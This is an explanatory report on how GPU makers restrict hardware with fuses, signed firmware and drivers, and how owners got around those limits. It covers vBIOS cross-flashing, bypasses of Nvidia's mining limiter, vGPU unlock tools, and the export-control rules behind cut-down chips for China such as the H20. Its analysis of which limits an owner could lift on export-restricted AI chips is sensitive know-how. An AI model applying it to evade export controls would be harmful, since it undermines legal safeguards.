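Even with signature checks, an owner can install an old version of the firmware that Nvidia signed before it noticed a flaw. Some devices prevent this with rollback protection. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a proposal for building rules for AI use into chips, describes how such a device stores a version number in secure memory and rejects firmware that is too old. Fuses are a good way to store the number, because the maker can blow another one with each important update and nobody can lower the count.

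### Why a blown fuse stays blown

One common type of fuse stores a bit in a strip of conducting material much thinner than a hair. A strong current pushes the material out of place, which raises the strip's electrical resistance. Other chips use an antifuse, a thin insulating layer that conducts once a high voltage punctures it. The chip cannot reverse either physical change.

To repair the strip, an owner would have to open the package, reach a structure less than a thousandth of a millimetre wide without damaging the dense wiring around it, and lay down new conductor. Laboratories can edit individual connections on a chip with an ion beam, but doing so for every blown fuse on every card would cost far more than buying the full version.

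Blowing more fuses does not help with a mask like the one in the example, because each additional 1 turns off another group, though other settings may work differently. Owners could also try to change the copy in the registers, but on a card with signed firmware, they had no access to code with enough privileges to do so.

### What another card's vBIOS still changes

In 2010, owners of the Radeon HD 6950 gained 128 arithmetic units by installing the HD 6970's vBIOS. In 2019, TechPowerUp's *Flashing Radeon RX 5700 with RX 5700 XT BIOS* tried the same kind of swap with two newer AMD cards. Both used the same die, which had 2,560 arithmetic units, but AMD had used fuses to disable 256 of them in the RX 5700.

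After the swap, Windows listed the RX 5700 as an RX 5700 XT, but the card still had 2,304 units. The name changed because the driver identifies the model by a revision number in the vBIOS. The vBIOS also contains the clock rates and the power limit, so the maximum clock rose from 1,725 to 1,905 MHz and the power limit from 150 to 180 watts. TechPowerUp expected the reverse swap to leave an XT with all its 2,560 units but lower limits.

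The converted card was about 7% faster, and up to 10% faster after further tuning. That left it 4% behind an unmodified XT, although the XT has 11% more compute units. The XT cost $399 and the RX 5700 $349, so a buyer could save $50 and lose very little performance.

The gain came mostly from power. A modern graphics card keeps raising its clock rate until it meets one of several limits, and on desktop cards this is most often the power limit, as Killian explains in *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3090 Ti BIOS Mod Unlocks Insane 890W Mode*. The power that a chip uses for switching follows roughly from

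power = C × voltage² × clock rate

where C depends on the design and on how much of the chip is busy. If the voltage stays the same, 20% more power allows a 20% higher clock rate. Higher clock rates usually need more voltage, though. If the voltage has to rise in the same proportion as the clock rate, power grows with the cube of the clock rate, and 20% more power allows only 6% more speed. Most real cards should land somewhere between these two cases.

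Laptops offered more room to raise performance because their makers often set low power limits to suit small cooling systems. In early 2021, PC Gamer's *These RTX 3080 gaming laptops get a 20% performance boost* reported that owners of an Asus laptop with a 115-watt RTX 3080 had installed the vBIOS from an MSI laptop that ran the same GPU at up to 155 watts. The best result in 3DMark Time Spy, a graphics test, was about 20% above the 11,407 points a reviewer had measured on the Asus. Other tuning probably contributed, since this compares the most successful enthusiast's result with that of an ordinary review sample. The average temperature during the test was only 72°C, which suggests the cooling could handle the extra power, at least for a short run.

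AMD's Radeon RX 9070, a 2025 desktop card, has eight fewer compute units than the RX 9070 XT. Tom's Hardware's *Radeon RX 9070 gains 25% performance in synthetic benchmarks* describes an owner who installed the XT's vBIOS and raised the power draw from 220 to 317 watts. Test scores rose by 15 to 20%, and after more tuning they exceeded those of an unmodified XT. HotHardware noted in its report on the same experiment that the card still lacked the eight compute units.

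| Card | Power, before and after | Clock gain the formula allows | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RX 5700 | 150 to 180 W | 6 to 20% | 7% |
| RTX 3080 laptop | 115 to 155 W | 10 to 35% | about 20% |
| RX 9070 | 220 to 317 W | 13 to 44% | 15 to 20% |

Extra power alone could explain all the measured gains. A restricted version can therefore match the full version without regaining any disabled units, provided the maker set its limits cautiously. An owner of the full version can raise its limits too, which puts it ahead again.

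Nvidia's signature checks did not prevent the laptop conversion. From the GeForce 900 series of 2014 onward, its gaming cards would not start with an altered vBIOS, but the MSI file was unaltered. The signature proves only that Nvidia approved the file, not that it suits a particular laptop. Separate checks on the model and brand can catch a mismatch, but they were easier to bypass.

The vBIOS still has to suit the board. Asus sells an RTX 5090 with an 800-watt limit, and Club386's *You can now juice up an Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090* reports that owners have installed its vBIOS on other RTX 5090s. On air-cooled cards, early attempts worked only if the board had three fan connectors. The Asus card also has a second power connection that most others lack. On those other cards, up to 800 watts must pass through a single cable of a type that has caused trouble at 600 watts and below.

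Killian describes a more extreme case from 2022, an RTX 3090 Ti whose owner had raised the power limit from 450 to 890 watts. In a stress test the card drew 945 watts, more than 300 through each of its three 150-watt connectors. It is unclear how the firmware file passed the signature check, but it may have been a signed version meant for extreme overclocking.

Changing the vBIOS helped cryptocurrency miners more than gamers. Miners measure a card by its hash rate, the number of attempts it makes per second at the puzzle that earns them coins, usually given in millions (MH/s). In *New Firmware Boosts RTX 3080 Ti Mining Speed By 21 Percent*, Klotz reported that a hidden power limit slowed the RTX 3080 Ti when its memory was busy. EVGA, a graphics card maker, released firmware that fixed the problem, and one owner's card went from 66 to 80 MH/s. Owners of other brands' cards installed EVGA's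 vBIOS, and one reached 91 MH/s.

About a month later, Tom's Hardware's *Cross Flashing Dell RTX 3080 Ti, RTX 3090 BIOSes Boosts Mining Performance* reported more than 110 MH/s from an RTX 3080 Ti running the vBIOS of Dell's RTX 3090. The swap worked only on certain cards, mainly from Dell and its Alienware brand, that had the same device number as the RTX 3090. The miner who published the discovery could not use it because his RTX 3080 Ti had a different number.

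An RTX 3090 has 82 SMs and an RTX 3080 Ti has 80. Nobody reported that the new vBIOS turned on the other two, and doing so would have increased the SM count by only 2.5%, while the hash rate rose by well over half. The more likely explanation is that Nvidia had built a mining limiter into the RTX 3080 Ti and left it out of the RTX 3090.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia introduced its Ethereum mining limiter with the RTX 3060 in February 2021 and later used it on most of the RTX 30 series under the name Lite Hash Rate (LHR). Unusually, the card had to run at full speed in games but at half speed when mining Ethereum. Nvidia could not do this by using fuses to turn units off, since games need the same units, so it relied on the driver to detect the Ethereum calculation.

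Before the launch, Nvidia told PC Gamer that nobody could hack the software to remove the limiter. PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'* quotes Nvidia's longer follow-up statement about a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the vBIOS. If an owner had deleted the limiter from the driver, the card would presumably have rejected that driver.

Nvidia accidentally removed the limiter less than a month after the launch. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* reported that Nvidia had published a driver for software developers that lacked part of the limiting code. Notebookcheck put the card's hash rate at 25 MH/s with the limiter and 45 to 50 MH/s with this driver. Nvidia confirmed that the driver contained code for internal use and withdrew it, but people had already copied it. The driver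 passed the handshake because it came from Nvidia.

The driver did not remove the limit from every card. According to Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, the incident revealed that the limiter also looked for cards with no monitor attached and cards on a very narrow PCIe connection. Both are common in mining machines that hold many cards.

Nvidia then changed the RTX 3060 so that cards shipped from mid-May 2021 required a newer driver and would not work with the leaked one. The new cards had the same name and specifications as the old ones, so a buyer could not tell them apart by the label. Nvidia did not say how it enforced the new requirement. Smith guessed that it had blown one or two additional fuses so that the chip would reject old vBIOS versions, and that the new vBIOS would reject old drivers. If he was right, Nvidia had extended rollback protection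 from the firmware to the driver.

The leaked driver was now useless on new cards, so miners tried to avoid detection instead. TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021) reported in August that a new version of the mining program NBMiner reached 68 to 70% of full speed. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 3060 Ti LHR Receives a 35% Hashrate Boost in NBMiner* (2021) relayed a test in which an RTX 3060 Ti went from 30 to 40.5 MH/s. NBMiner worked around the limiter by triggering it less.

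In February 2022, a hacking group called LAPSUS$ stole files from Nvidia, including source code for its drivers and firmware. TechPowerUp reported that the group demanded that Nvidia remove the limiter and offered a complete bypass for sale. Around the same time, a program that promised to fully unlock LHR cards turned out to contain malware. Miners were easy targets because a program that changes a card's firmware or driver needs extensive control over the computer.

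NiceHash, a marketplace for mining power, released a working bypass in May 2022. Its mining program restored 100% of the mining speed on every limited card except the RTX 3050 and the 12-gigabyte RTX 3080, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. The Polish site Benchmark.pl confirmed the result with its own test. The two exceptions had a newer version of the limiter. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* soon reported that NiceHash had reached 90% of full speed on those cards.

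The revised limiter had lasted about three months before a partial bypass and a year before a full one. It was difficult for Nvidia to protect because it could only recognise mining by how a program behaved, and the miners, who wrote the program, could change it, watch the hash rate and try again as often as they liked. Stricter detection would have risked slowing down games and other legitimate programs that happened to use the memory in a similar way.

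In September 2022, Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining, and the limiter lost its purpose. TechPowerUp judged that the limiter had failed, and that only the crash in cryptocurrency prices and the end of Ethereum mining had brought graphics card prices back to a level gamers would accept. That may be somewhat harsh, because for about a year after May 2021, a miner who bought a new limited card got 50 to 70% of its full mining speed. This must have made the cards less attractive to miners, even if demand was so high that they sold out anyway.

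### Virtual machines and the driver

Nvidia also used its driver to keep gaming cards out of another professional market, the servers on which companies run many virtual machines at once. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one. Passthrough gives a single virtual machine a whole graphics card, while vGPU, an Nvidia product for businesses, lets several share one.

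For years, Nvidia's driver for its GeForce gaming cards stopped with "error 43" when it ran inside a Windows virtual machine. StorageReview points out that the chip was fully capable of passthrough, which gives a virtual machine direct access to the card. Owners had long used software tricks to get around the error. On 30 March 2021, Nvidia released a driver that officially supported passthrough on GeForce cards without new hardware or a new vBIOS.

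Nvidia did not open vGPU in the same way, but hobbyists got around the restriction within two weeks. Subramaniam (2021), in *Hack allows unlocking GPU virtualization functionality on consumer NVIDIA cards*, reported on a program that made vGPU work on a number of gaming cards. According to HotHardware's *How To Unlock NVIDIA Virtualization On GeForce GPUs*, Nvidia's driver used a card's device number to determine whether it could use vGPU. The program substituted the number of a supported professional card. The Radeon 9500 had the same weakness almost twenty years earlier.

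Getting past the check did not give a buyer the software licence or support that business customers pay for. A reply in *vGPU for consumer hardware*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, explains that vGPU needs special software on the server and inside each virtual machine, which Nvidia licenses along with support. A hobbyist could experiment at home, but a company still had to buy a licence to run the feature legally.

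### How each kind of barrier failed

Driver restrictions were the weakest. Nothing in the chip or firmware backed up the device-number check on vGPU, and one small program could defeat it. Nvidia strengthened the mining limiter by tying the driver to the card. After May 2021, miners stopped trying to replace the driver and worked on disguising the mining instead.

Signed firmware resisted attack for much longer. The successful attacks exploited mistakes in the checking process, without forging an RSA signature. hexkyz and SciresM began examining the Switch's Falcon in 2018, and in November 2021 they published an account of how they had broken its secure mode. The result applied to an older version of Falcon than the one in the RTX 30 series, but it showed that Nvidia's most protected code could contain exploitable errors.

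On gaming cards, the ban on altered vBIOS files lasted from 2014 until August 2023, when TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA BIOS Signature Lock Broken* (2023) announced two programs that got around it on cards up to the RTX 20 series. Forum members had written the programs independently. On newer cards, up to the RTX 4090, the programs could install a vBIOS from another model but not an altered one. TechPowerUp checked both programs for malware by hand.

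An attacker can also target the hardware that checks the firmware's signature. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes fault injection, in which the attacker briefly disturbs the chip's supply voltage during the check. On an unprotected chip, this can make an invalid signature pass, and the chip then runs firmware that its maker never approved.

Fuse limits held throughout the period. Even for the older Nvidia cards where owners could now write their own vBIOS, TechPowerUp listed only clock rates, voltages, power limits and fan speeds as benefits, with no additional SMs. This may be partly because few people had much to gain. On a gaming card like the RX 5700, the missing units made about a 4% difference in performance, and an owner could close most of the gap to the full version by raising the power limit.

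Buyers had more to gain from unlocking the CMP 170HX mining card, because Nvidia had held back far more of its performance. Its limits lasted until June 2026, when, KOCPC reports, the researcher Jon Pry published a way to lift several of them through a flaw in Falcon's firmware, without restoring any fuses.

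## 2022 to 2026: AI chips cut down for export to China

Since October 2022, exporters have needed a US government licence to ship the fastest AI chips to China. Nvidia and AMD responded with restricted versions that stay just below the legal limits. Buyers in the earlier cases could pay more for the full version, but a Chinese company usually could not buy it legally at any price, so an unlock could be worth far more to the company than the difference in list price.

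### The October 2022 rule

The first rule was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The Bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. It wanted to slow China's military use of AI and supercomputers, and it defined the chips it was worried about by two numbers. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both:

- **Arithmetic:** trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, came to 4,800 or more.
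- **Data transfer:** the chip could exchange 600 gigabytes per second or more with other chips, counting both directions and all connections except those to memory.

The A100 exceeded both limits. It performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 312 × 16 is 4,992. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the product is the same. Its NVLink connections carry 300 gigabytes per second in each direction, or 600 in total, and its PCIe connection adds another 64.

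The rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the forbidden transfer rate. A maker therefore could not ship an A100 with a slower setting and leave the customer to change it back. The arithmetic condition did not include this wording. For both numbers, a technical note required exporters to use the highest value the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure.

### A800: a slower connection between chips

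A month after the rule appeared, Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022) reported that Chinese computer sellers were advertising a new Nvidia chip, the A800. According to Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, a guide for people selling Lenovo servers, the A800 differed from the A100 only in its NVLink speed, 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. It had the same 312 TFLOPS for AI and up to 80 gigabytes of memory.

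Lenovo's guide also lists 8,192 FP32 units and 512 tensor cores for the A800, which are the counts for a GA100 die with all 128 SMs working. But the speed it lists, 19.5 TFLOPS, fits only 108 SMs, the same number as in the A100. The unit counts are therefore almost certainly a mistake rather than evidence that Chinese buyers got extra hardware.

With PCIe included, the A800's transfer rate was 464 gigabytes per second, below the limit of 600. Nvidia could also have avoided the rule by leaving NVLink alone and switching off five more SMs. That would have left 103, lowered the arithmetic figure to about 4,760 and reduced the chip's speed by less than 5%. But it would not have helped with the newer H100, whose arithmetic figure is more than three times the limit, while slowing the connection worked for both chips.

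Nvidia told Reuters that the A800 met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market*. This closely follows the wording of the rule, which covered chips "programmable to have" the forbidden rate. If a customer could have restored the full speed by installing different firmware, Nvidia would have needed a licence to export the A800. The statement was partly a legal claim, and Nvidia did not say what would happen if someone attacked the chip's security.

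The A800 seems more likely to be limited by its hardware than by its driver and firmware. In AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*, a spokesperson said that the A800's hardware "ensures" that it always stays within the limit. A fuse would fit this description well. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* guessed that Nvidia had instead used something like its mining limiter, which relied on the driver and firmware.

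The limit is probably not in the parts that connect the cards. Two A800s in ordinary PCIe slots exchange data through an NVLink bridge that plugs into both, and Lenovo sold the same bridge for other Nvidia cards of that generation. An owner could not have regained the missing speed by buying a better bridge.

### H800: less NVLink and almost no FP64

Nvidia made the H800 from the H100 in the same way. Reuters' source in the Chinese chip industry said only that the H800's NVLink speed was about half the H100's. The main version of the H100 has an NVLink speed of 900 gigabytes per second, so half would be 450. An early report by Tom's Hardware gave 300, a calculated figure rather than a specification, which is half the A100's speed of 600.

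Two later sources list 400 for the H800 and 900 for the H100. One is a table that the blogger zrss, who could not find an official specification, compiled from resellers and Chinese video reviewers. The other is *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper by engineers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which owned a large number of H800s.

Nvidia probably turned off whole NVLink connections instead of slowing all of them down. Each connection on the A100 and H100 carries 50 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. The A100 has 12 connections and the H100 has 18, so the 400 gigabytes per second of the A800 and H800 equals exactly eight connections. Slowing every connection would have required odd fractions of full speed, two thirds for the A800 and four ninths for the H800.

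The H800 also lost nearly all its speed in FP64, the 64-bit arithmetic that scientists use for precise simulations. In zrss's table, FP64 speed drops from 34 TFLOPS to 1, or from 67 to 1 on the tensor cores. AI training rarely uses FP64, and the table lists the same speeds for both chips in the shorter formats that AI uses.

The rule's test for individual chips did not require this cut. Nvidia may have made it because of a separate restriction on supercomputers. The Bureau defined these as systems that reach 100,000 TFLOPS in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200,000 in 32-bit, within a certain volume. It would take about 1,500 H100s to reach the 64-bit limit, or about 100,000 H800s. However, about 3,000 of either chip would reach the 32-bit limit, so the cut would not have kept large H800 clusters out of the definition. When Reuters asked what had changed, Nvidia said only that its 800-series products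 were "fully compliant with export control regulations".

How much a slower connection matters depends on the program. Suppose one step of a training run takes an H100 0.9 seconds of arithmetic and 0.1 seconds of exchanging data over NVLink. On an H800 the exchange takes 2.25 times as long, so the step takes 1.125 seconds, or 12.5% longer. If the program can exchange data while it calculates, the difference may disappear.

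### How DeepSeek worked around the slower connection

DeepSeek trained its V3 language model on 2,048 H800s. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the company's engineers arranged the work so that the chips spent little time waiting for data.

V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token, a word or piece of a word. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks called experts, and the model picks eight of them for each token. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers, so the data for each token had to travel to the GPUs that held its eight experts, and the results had to travel back.

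Two networks carried this traffic. Inside a server, NVLink delivered about 160 gigabytes per second in each direction in practice. Between servers, the H800s used InfiniBand, a network for data centres, at 50 gigabytes per second for each GPU. DeepSeek's engineers dealt with the traffic as follows:

1. They let each token go to experts in at most four servers, which limited how often its data crossed the slower network.
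2. They sent the data across InfiniBand once for each server, and NVLink then distributed it to the right GPUs inside.
3. They set aside 20 of each chip's 132 SMs to manage the traffic, using low-level instructions tuned for the job.
4. They processed two streams of data at once, so that a GPU could calculate with one while it exchanged data for the other.

Overlapping calculation with communication between servers was particularly important. The technical report gives the ratio of the two as about one to one, so without any overlap the arithmetic units would have been idle roughly half the time.

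DeepSeek also avoided tensor parallelism in training. This common technique splits each large multiplication among several GPUs, which then exchange results many times in every layer. It depends heavily on NVLink, and *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* gives the H800's limited bandwidth as the reason for avoiding it. The engineers had to save memory in other ways so the model would still fit.

Export controls may explain less of this than it seems. The 50-gigabyte-per-second InfiniBand link between servers was the tighter bottleneck, and H100 clusters commonly use the same link. NVLink was 3.2 times as fast, so it could pass each token on to an average of 3.2 experts per server before becoming the slower link. V3 sent each token to only two experts per server when the token's eight experts were spread evenly over four servers. For this traffic, the H100's full NVLink speed of 900 gigabytes per second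 would probably have made little difference.

The workaround could not restore the NVLink connections. Other companies would have had to redesign their models and software to benefit, and a model that relied on tensor parallelism would still have run into the NVLink limit. While 20 SMs, 15% of the chip's total, handled the traffic, their tensor cores did no computation for the model. Some of that loss would have occurred on an H100 too, since its SMs often handle communication.

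DeepSeek's approach worked because the H800 kept the H100's full speed in AI arithmetic. The next version of the export rules no longer allowed chips sold to China to keep that speed.

### The 2023 rule: total speed and density

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the test. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that the Bureau had learned that chips below the old limits could train AI models almost as well as the ones it controlled. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Bureau removed the transfer rate, which Nvidia had designed its Chinese versions around. The Bureau's commentary on the rule says that it kept the transfer rate, but the new legal definition of a controlled AI chip does not include it.

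The new definition uses total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × multiply-and-add operations per second, in trillions × bit length

Each multiply-and-add again counts as two operations. Manufacturers usually count them this way too, so an exporter can multiply the advertised speed by the bit length. If a chip supports several formats, the rule uses the highest result.

Exporters must leave out the gain from sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Nvidia often advertises speeds that include this gain, which doubles them. The H100's advertised speed on 8-bit numbers, for example, is 3,958 TFLOPS, or 1,979 without sparsity. Multiplying 1,979 by the bit length of 8 gives a TPP of 15,832.

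The Bureau also added performance density, which is the TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimetres. Without it, a company could buy many small chips, each below the TPP limit. A hypothetical chip with one eighth of the H100's area and speed would have a TPP of 1,979, and eight of them would match the H100's arithmetic speed. But its density would be the same as the H100's, about 19, which is far above what the rule allows.

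For data-centre chips, the combined limits are:

| TPP | Density at which controls apply |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | 3.2 or more |
| Below 1,600 | None |

The strictest controls apply to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. For the less powerful controlled chips, the Bureau created an exception that let exporters notify it and wait 25 days for a decision. Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800.

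The A800 and H800 had the same arithmetic speed as the full versions, so they now needed licences too. Lenovo's guide listed the A800 as withdrawn on 26 October 2023, the day after the government published the rule.

### Whether disabled units count

The 2023 rule has no explicit provision for disabled units in either of its numbers. In practice, they do not add to the TPP. The speed should be the highest that is "theoretically possible", which might seem to include them, but under the next sentence exporters must again assume the highest value the manufacturer claims, and Nvidia does not advertise the speed of SMs that it has switched off.

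An answer in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) says to count the whole area of each logic die, including the memory circuits built into it but not HBM. The answer doesn't mention disabled SMs, but they are physically part of the die, so their area belongs in the calculation.

A large die with many units switched off has a low density, so makers have a reason to cut down a powerful chip instead of designing a small one. A chip with a TPP of 2,368, for instance, needs a die larger than 740 square millimetres to stay below a density of 3.2. An Nvidia chip with the same speed but a smaller die would have needed a licence.

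The 2023 definition also lacks the words "programmable to have". A speed that a firmware update would restore is arguably "theoretically possible" and so should count, but the text no longer covers such speeds explicitly.

### The H20: two cuts in one chip

Nvidia's answer to the 2023 rule came within weeks. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, reported in November that Nvidia already had samples of three new chips, the H20, L20 and L2, which came very close to the limits on speed and density. The published specifications bear this out:

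| Chip | 16-bit speed | TPP | Die area | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, A800 | 312 TFLOPS | 4,992 | 826 mm² | 6.0 |
| H100, H800 | 989 TFLOPS | 15,832 | 814 mm² | 19.4 |
| H20 | 148 TFLOPS | 2,368 | 814 mm² | 2.9 |
| L20 | 119.5 TFLOPS | 1,912 | 609 mm² | 3.1 |
| L2 | 96.5 TFLOPS | 1,544 | 294 mm² | 5.3 |

Each of the three new chips falls outside the export restrictions for a slightly different reason. The H20 is just under the TPP limit of 2,400, the L20 is just under the density limit of 3.2, and the L2's density does not matter because its TPP is below 1,600.

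The H20 uses the same die design as the H100. Published specifications give it 78 active SMs, compared with 132 on the H100. The H100's 132 SMs deliver 989 TFLOPS, or 7.5 each, so 78 of them should deliver

78 × 7.5 = 585 TFLOPS

But Nvidia rates the H20 at 148 TFLOPS, only a quarter of that, so it must have slowed down the tensor cores in the remaining SMs as well as switching off other SMs. This conclusion does not depend on the exact SM count. At the H100's speed per SM, 20 SMs would be enough for 148 TFLOPS, so the published count would have to be almost four times the true number for switched-off SMs alone to explain the rating.

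Ordinary FP32 arithmetic, which does not use the tensor cores, was reduced much less. The H20 is rated at 44 TFLOPS, about two thirds of the H100's 67. This is slightly more than 78 SMs should produce at the H100's clock rate, which suggests that Nvidia assumed a higher clock or that one of the published figures is inexact. Either way, Nvidia chose to limit AI calculations more, much as it had singled out one instruction on the CMP 170HX mining card.

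A complete unlock would have to raise the H20's TPP from 2,368 to 15,832, a factor of 6.7. Removing only one of the two limits would help by very different amounts:

| What the owner restores | 16-bit speed | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 148 TFLOPS | 2,368 |
| The 54 missing SMs only | 250 TFLOPS | about 4,000 |
| Full tensor speed only | 585 TFLOPS | about 9,400 |
| Both | 989 TFLOPS | 15,832 |

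Restoring full tensor speed would thus be worth far more than restoring the missing SMs. It would also avoid defective SMs, because the 78 active ones have already passed Nvidia's tests. Most of the other 54 probably work too, but an owner would not know in advance which ones.

Nvidia probably enforces both limits with fuses or with firmware controlled by fuses, though it has not published its method. An owner who restored everything might also need better cooling and a stronger power supply to use the chip fully, because Nvidia designed the H20 for 400 watts and the fastest H100 for 700.

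### Why Chinese companies bought the H20 anyway

Patel and colleagues calculated that the H20, one of the new chips, would run language models over 20% faster than the H100. This was possible because the 2023 rule did not limit memory speed. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of HBM with a speed of 4 terabytes per second, while the H100 has 80 gigabytes at 3.35 terabytes per second. The H20 also has the H100's full NVLink speed of 900 gigabytes per second, because the rule no longer restricted the transfer rate.

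To produce one token, a GPU reads all the parameters that the model uses for it and performs about two operations with each. With 16-bit parameters, which take up two bytes each, that is about one operation per byte. The H20 can perform 37 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, and the H100 can perform 295. When only a few people are using the model, both chips therefore spend most of their time waiting for memory, and the H20's memory is 19% faster than the H100's.

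The comparison changes when a GPU serves many people at once, because it can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. By this rough calculation, arithmetic speed becomes the limit at about 37 simultaneous requests on the H20 and about 295 on the H100. Real programs also read data specific to each conversation, so these figures are approximate. Training uses each parameter for thousands of tokens at a time, so the H100's advantage there is close to the theoretical 6.7 times.

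A workaround like DeepSeek's would not help much with training on the H20. DeepSeek's engineers kept the H800's arithmetic units busy while data was being transferred. On the H20, the arithmetic units are the bottleneck, and scheduling the work differently cannot raise their maximum speed.

### Gaming cards with a D in the name

The 2023 rule also affected Nvidia's fastest gaming card, the RTX 4090, because chips outside data centres are exempt only below a TPP of 4,800. The RTX 4090 has 128 SMs and a TPP of about 5,285. In December 2023, Nvidia launched the RTX 4090 D for China with 114 SMs at the same advertised clock rate, which reduced the TPP to about 4,710.

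Here the missing SMs account for the entire reduction. Turning them back on would make the card at most 12% faster, and the owner would need to get past the fuses that presumably disable them. Raising the clock rate is much easier, and an increase of 2%, from 2.52 to 2.57 gigahertz, would bring the actual speed above the legal limit. This would not retroactively make the sale illegal, because the exporter had to use the speed Nvidia claimed.

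The RTX 5090 D, which Nvidia launched in January 2025 as part of its next generation, Blackwell, has the same 170 SMs and 32 gigabytes of memory as the RTX 5090. This time Nvidia lowered only the AI speed, from 3,352 to 2,375 trillion operations per second. Those figures are for 4-bit numbers and include sparsity. Halving them to remove the effect of sparsity, then multiplying by the bit length of 4, gives a TPP of 6,704 for the RTX 5090 and 4,750 for the RTX 5090 D.

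Games therefore run at almost the same speed on both cards, while AI programs can run up to 29% slower. The SMs are on and working, so an unlock would only have to remove the limit on their tensor cores. Nvidia has not said whether this limit is in fuses, firmware or both.

In August 2025, Nvidia replaced this card with a second version that has 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32 and 25% less memory bandwidth. Unlike the AI speed limit, this reduction also affects the circuit board, which carries fewer memory chips. To restore the full capacity, an owner would have to add memory chips to the board, and the GPU would have to work with them.

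### AMD's MI308 and a smaller Blackwell chip

AMD sells the MI308 in China as a restricted version of its MI300X data-centre chip. AMD has published much less about the MI308 than Nvidia has about the H20, so it is hard to tell how much of the reduction comes from disabled units and how much from slower ones.

The rules show roughly how much performance AMD had to remove. The MI300X contains eight dies for arithmetic and four larger ones for memory access and communication. Under the Bureau's answer on die area, exporters must add up the areas of all such logic dies if they use modern, non-planar transistors. Published estimates put the MI300X's total at about 2,400 square millimetres. A chip that large can have a TPP of up to about 3,840 before its performance density reaches 1.6. The MI300X's TPP is about 20,900, so AMD had to cut the speed to less than a fifth of the original, but it could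 still offer up to 60% more than Nvidia could with the H20.

Nvidia planned a Blackwell data-centre chip called the B30A. According to news reports from August 2025, it would have one large die instead of the full B300's two, and about half the speed. If so, an owner could not unlock the second die, because it would not be in the package. This is the safest kind of restriction for the government, although the B30A would still be far faster than an H20.

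### Licences since 2025

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, even though the chip met the published limits. Nvidia reported in a securities filing that the requirement also covered chips with the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. AMD received a similar notice about the MI308. That August, both companies agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from these chips in China in return for licences.

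The next change made a much faster chip available: Nvidia's H200, which has the H100's arithmetic speed and more memory. On 13 January 2026, the Bureau began to consider licences for the H200 and comparable chips case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them (Tang and Tran, 2026, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*). Tang and Tran note that the decision did not extend to Blackwell, Nvidia's more advanced generation.

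Under the licences, an exporter could send China no more than half as many chips as it shipped to equivalent users in the United States, and it had to certify that the exports would not significantly delay American orders. The Chinese buyer had to identify its users and prevent unauthorised remote access. The chips had to pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff.

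Some researchers estimated that China could buy just under a million H200s under this policy. How many it would buy also depended on the Chinese government. According to reports that Tang and Tran cite, Beijing sometimes approved a company's imports only if the company also bought a minimum share of Chinese chips. Tang and Tran doubt that US officials could reliably check who was using the H200s once they were in China.

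Other controls remained in place. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security published guidance on enforcing licence requirements for companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed in June that this guidance covered the most tightly controlled AI chips and the computers that contain them.

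A Chinese company that can get a licensed H200 has little reason to unlock an H20. Even if every SM and the full tensor speed were restored, the H20 would only match the arithmetic speed of the H200, which the company could buy with a warranty, and would still have less memory. The incentive is stronger for companies that cannot get a licence, or that already own thousands of H20s.

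## 2021 to 2026: graphics cards rebuilt with more memory

Buyers who could not switch on more SMs could still get more memory by having extra chips soldered onto their cards. A few repair technicians tried this as an experiment in 2021. By 2026, shops in Japan and the United Arab Emirates offered it as a service, and Chinese workshops sold converted cards in quantity, mostly for running AI models. The rebuild does not change the fuses. It works because Nvidia uses the same GPU dies in professional cards with at least twice the memory, so the gaming card's GPU can already support the extra memory.

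### Channels, chips and the two sides of the board

A GPU reaches its memory through several channels, each 32 bits wide. On most gaming cards every channel leads to one chip of a memory type called GDDR. A channel can also serve two chips, one on each side of the board, and each chip then uses half of the channel's data lines. Engineers call this clamshell mode. The total follows from three numbers:

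capacity = channels × chips per channel × capacity of one chip

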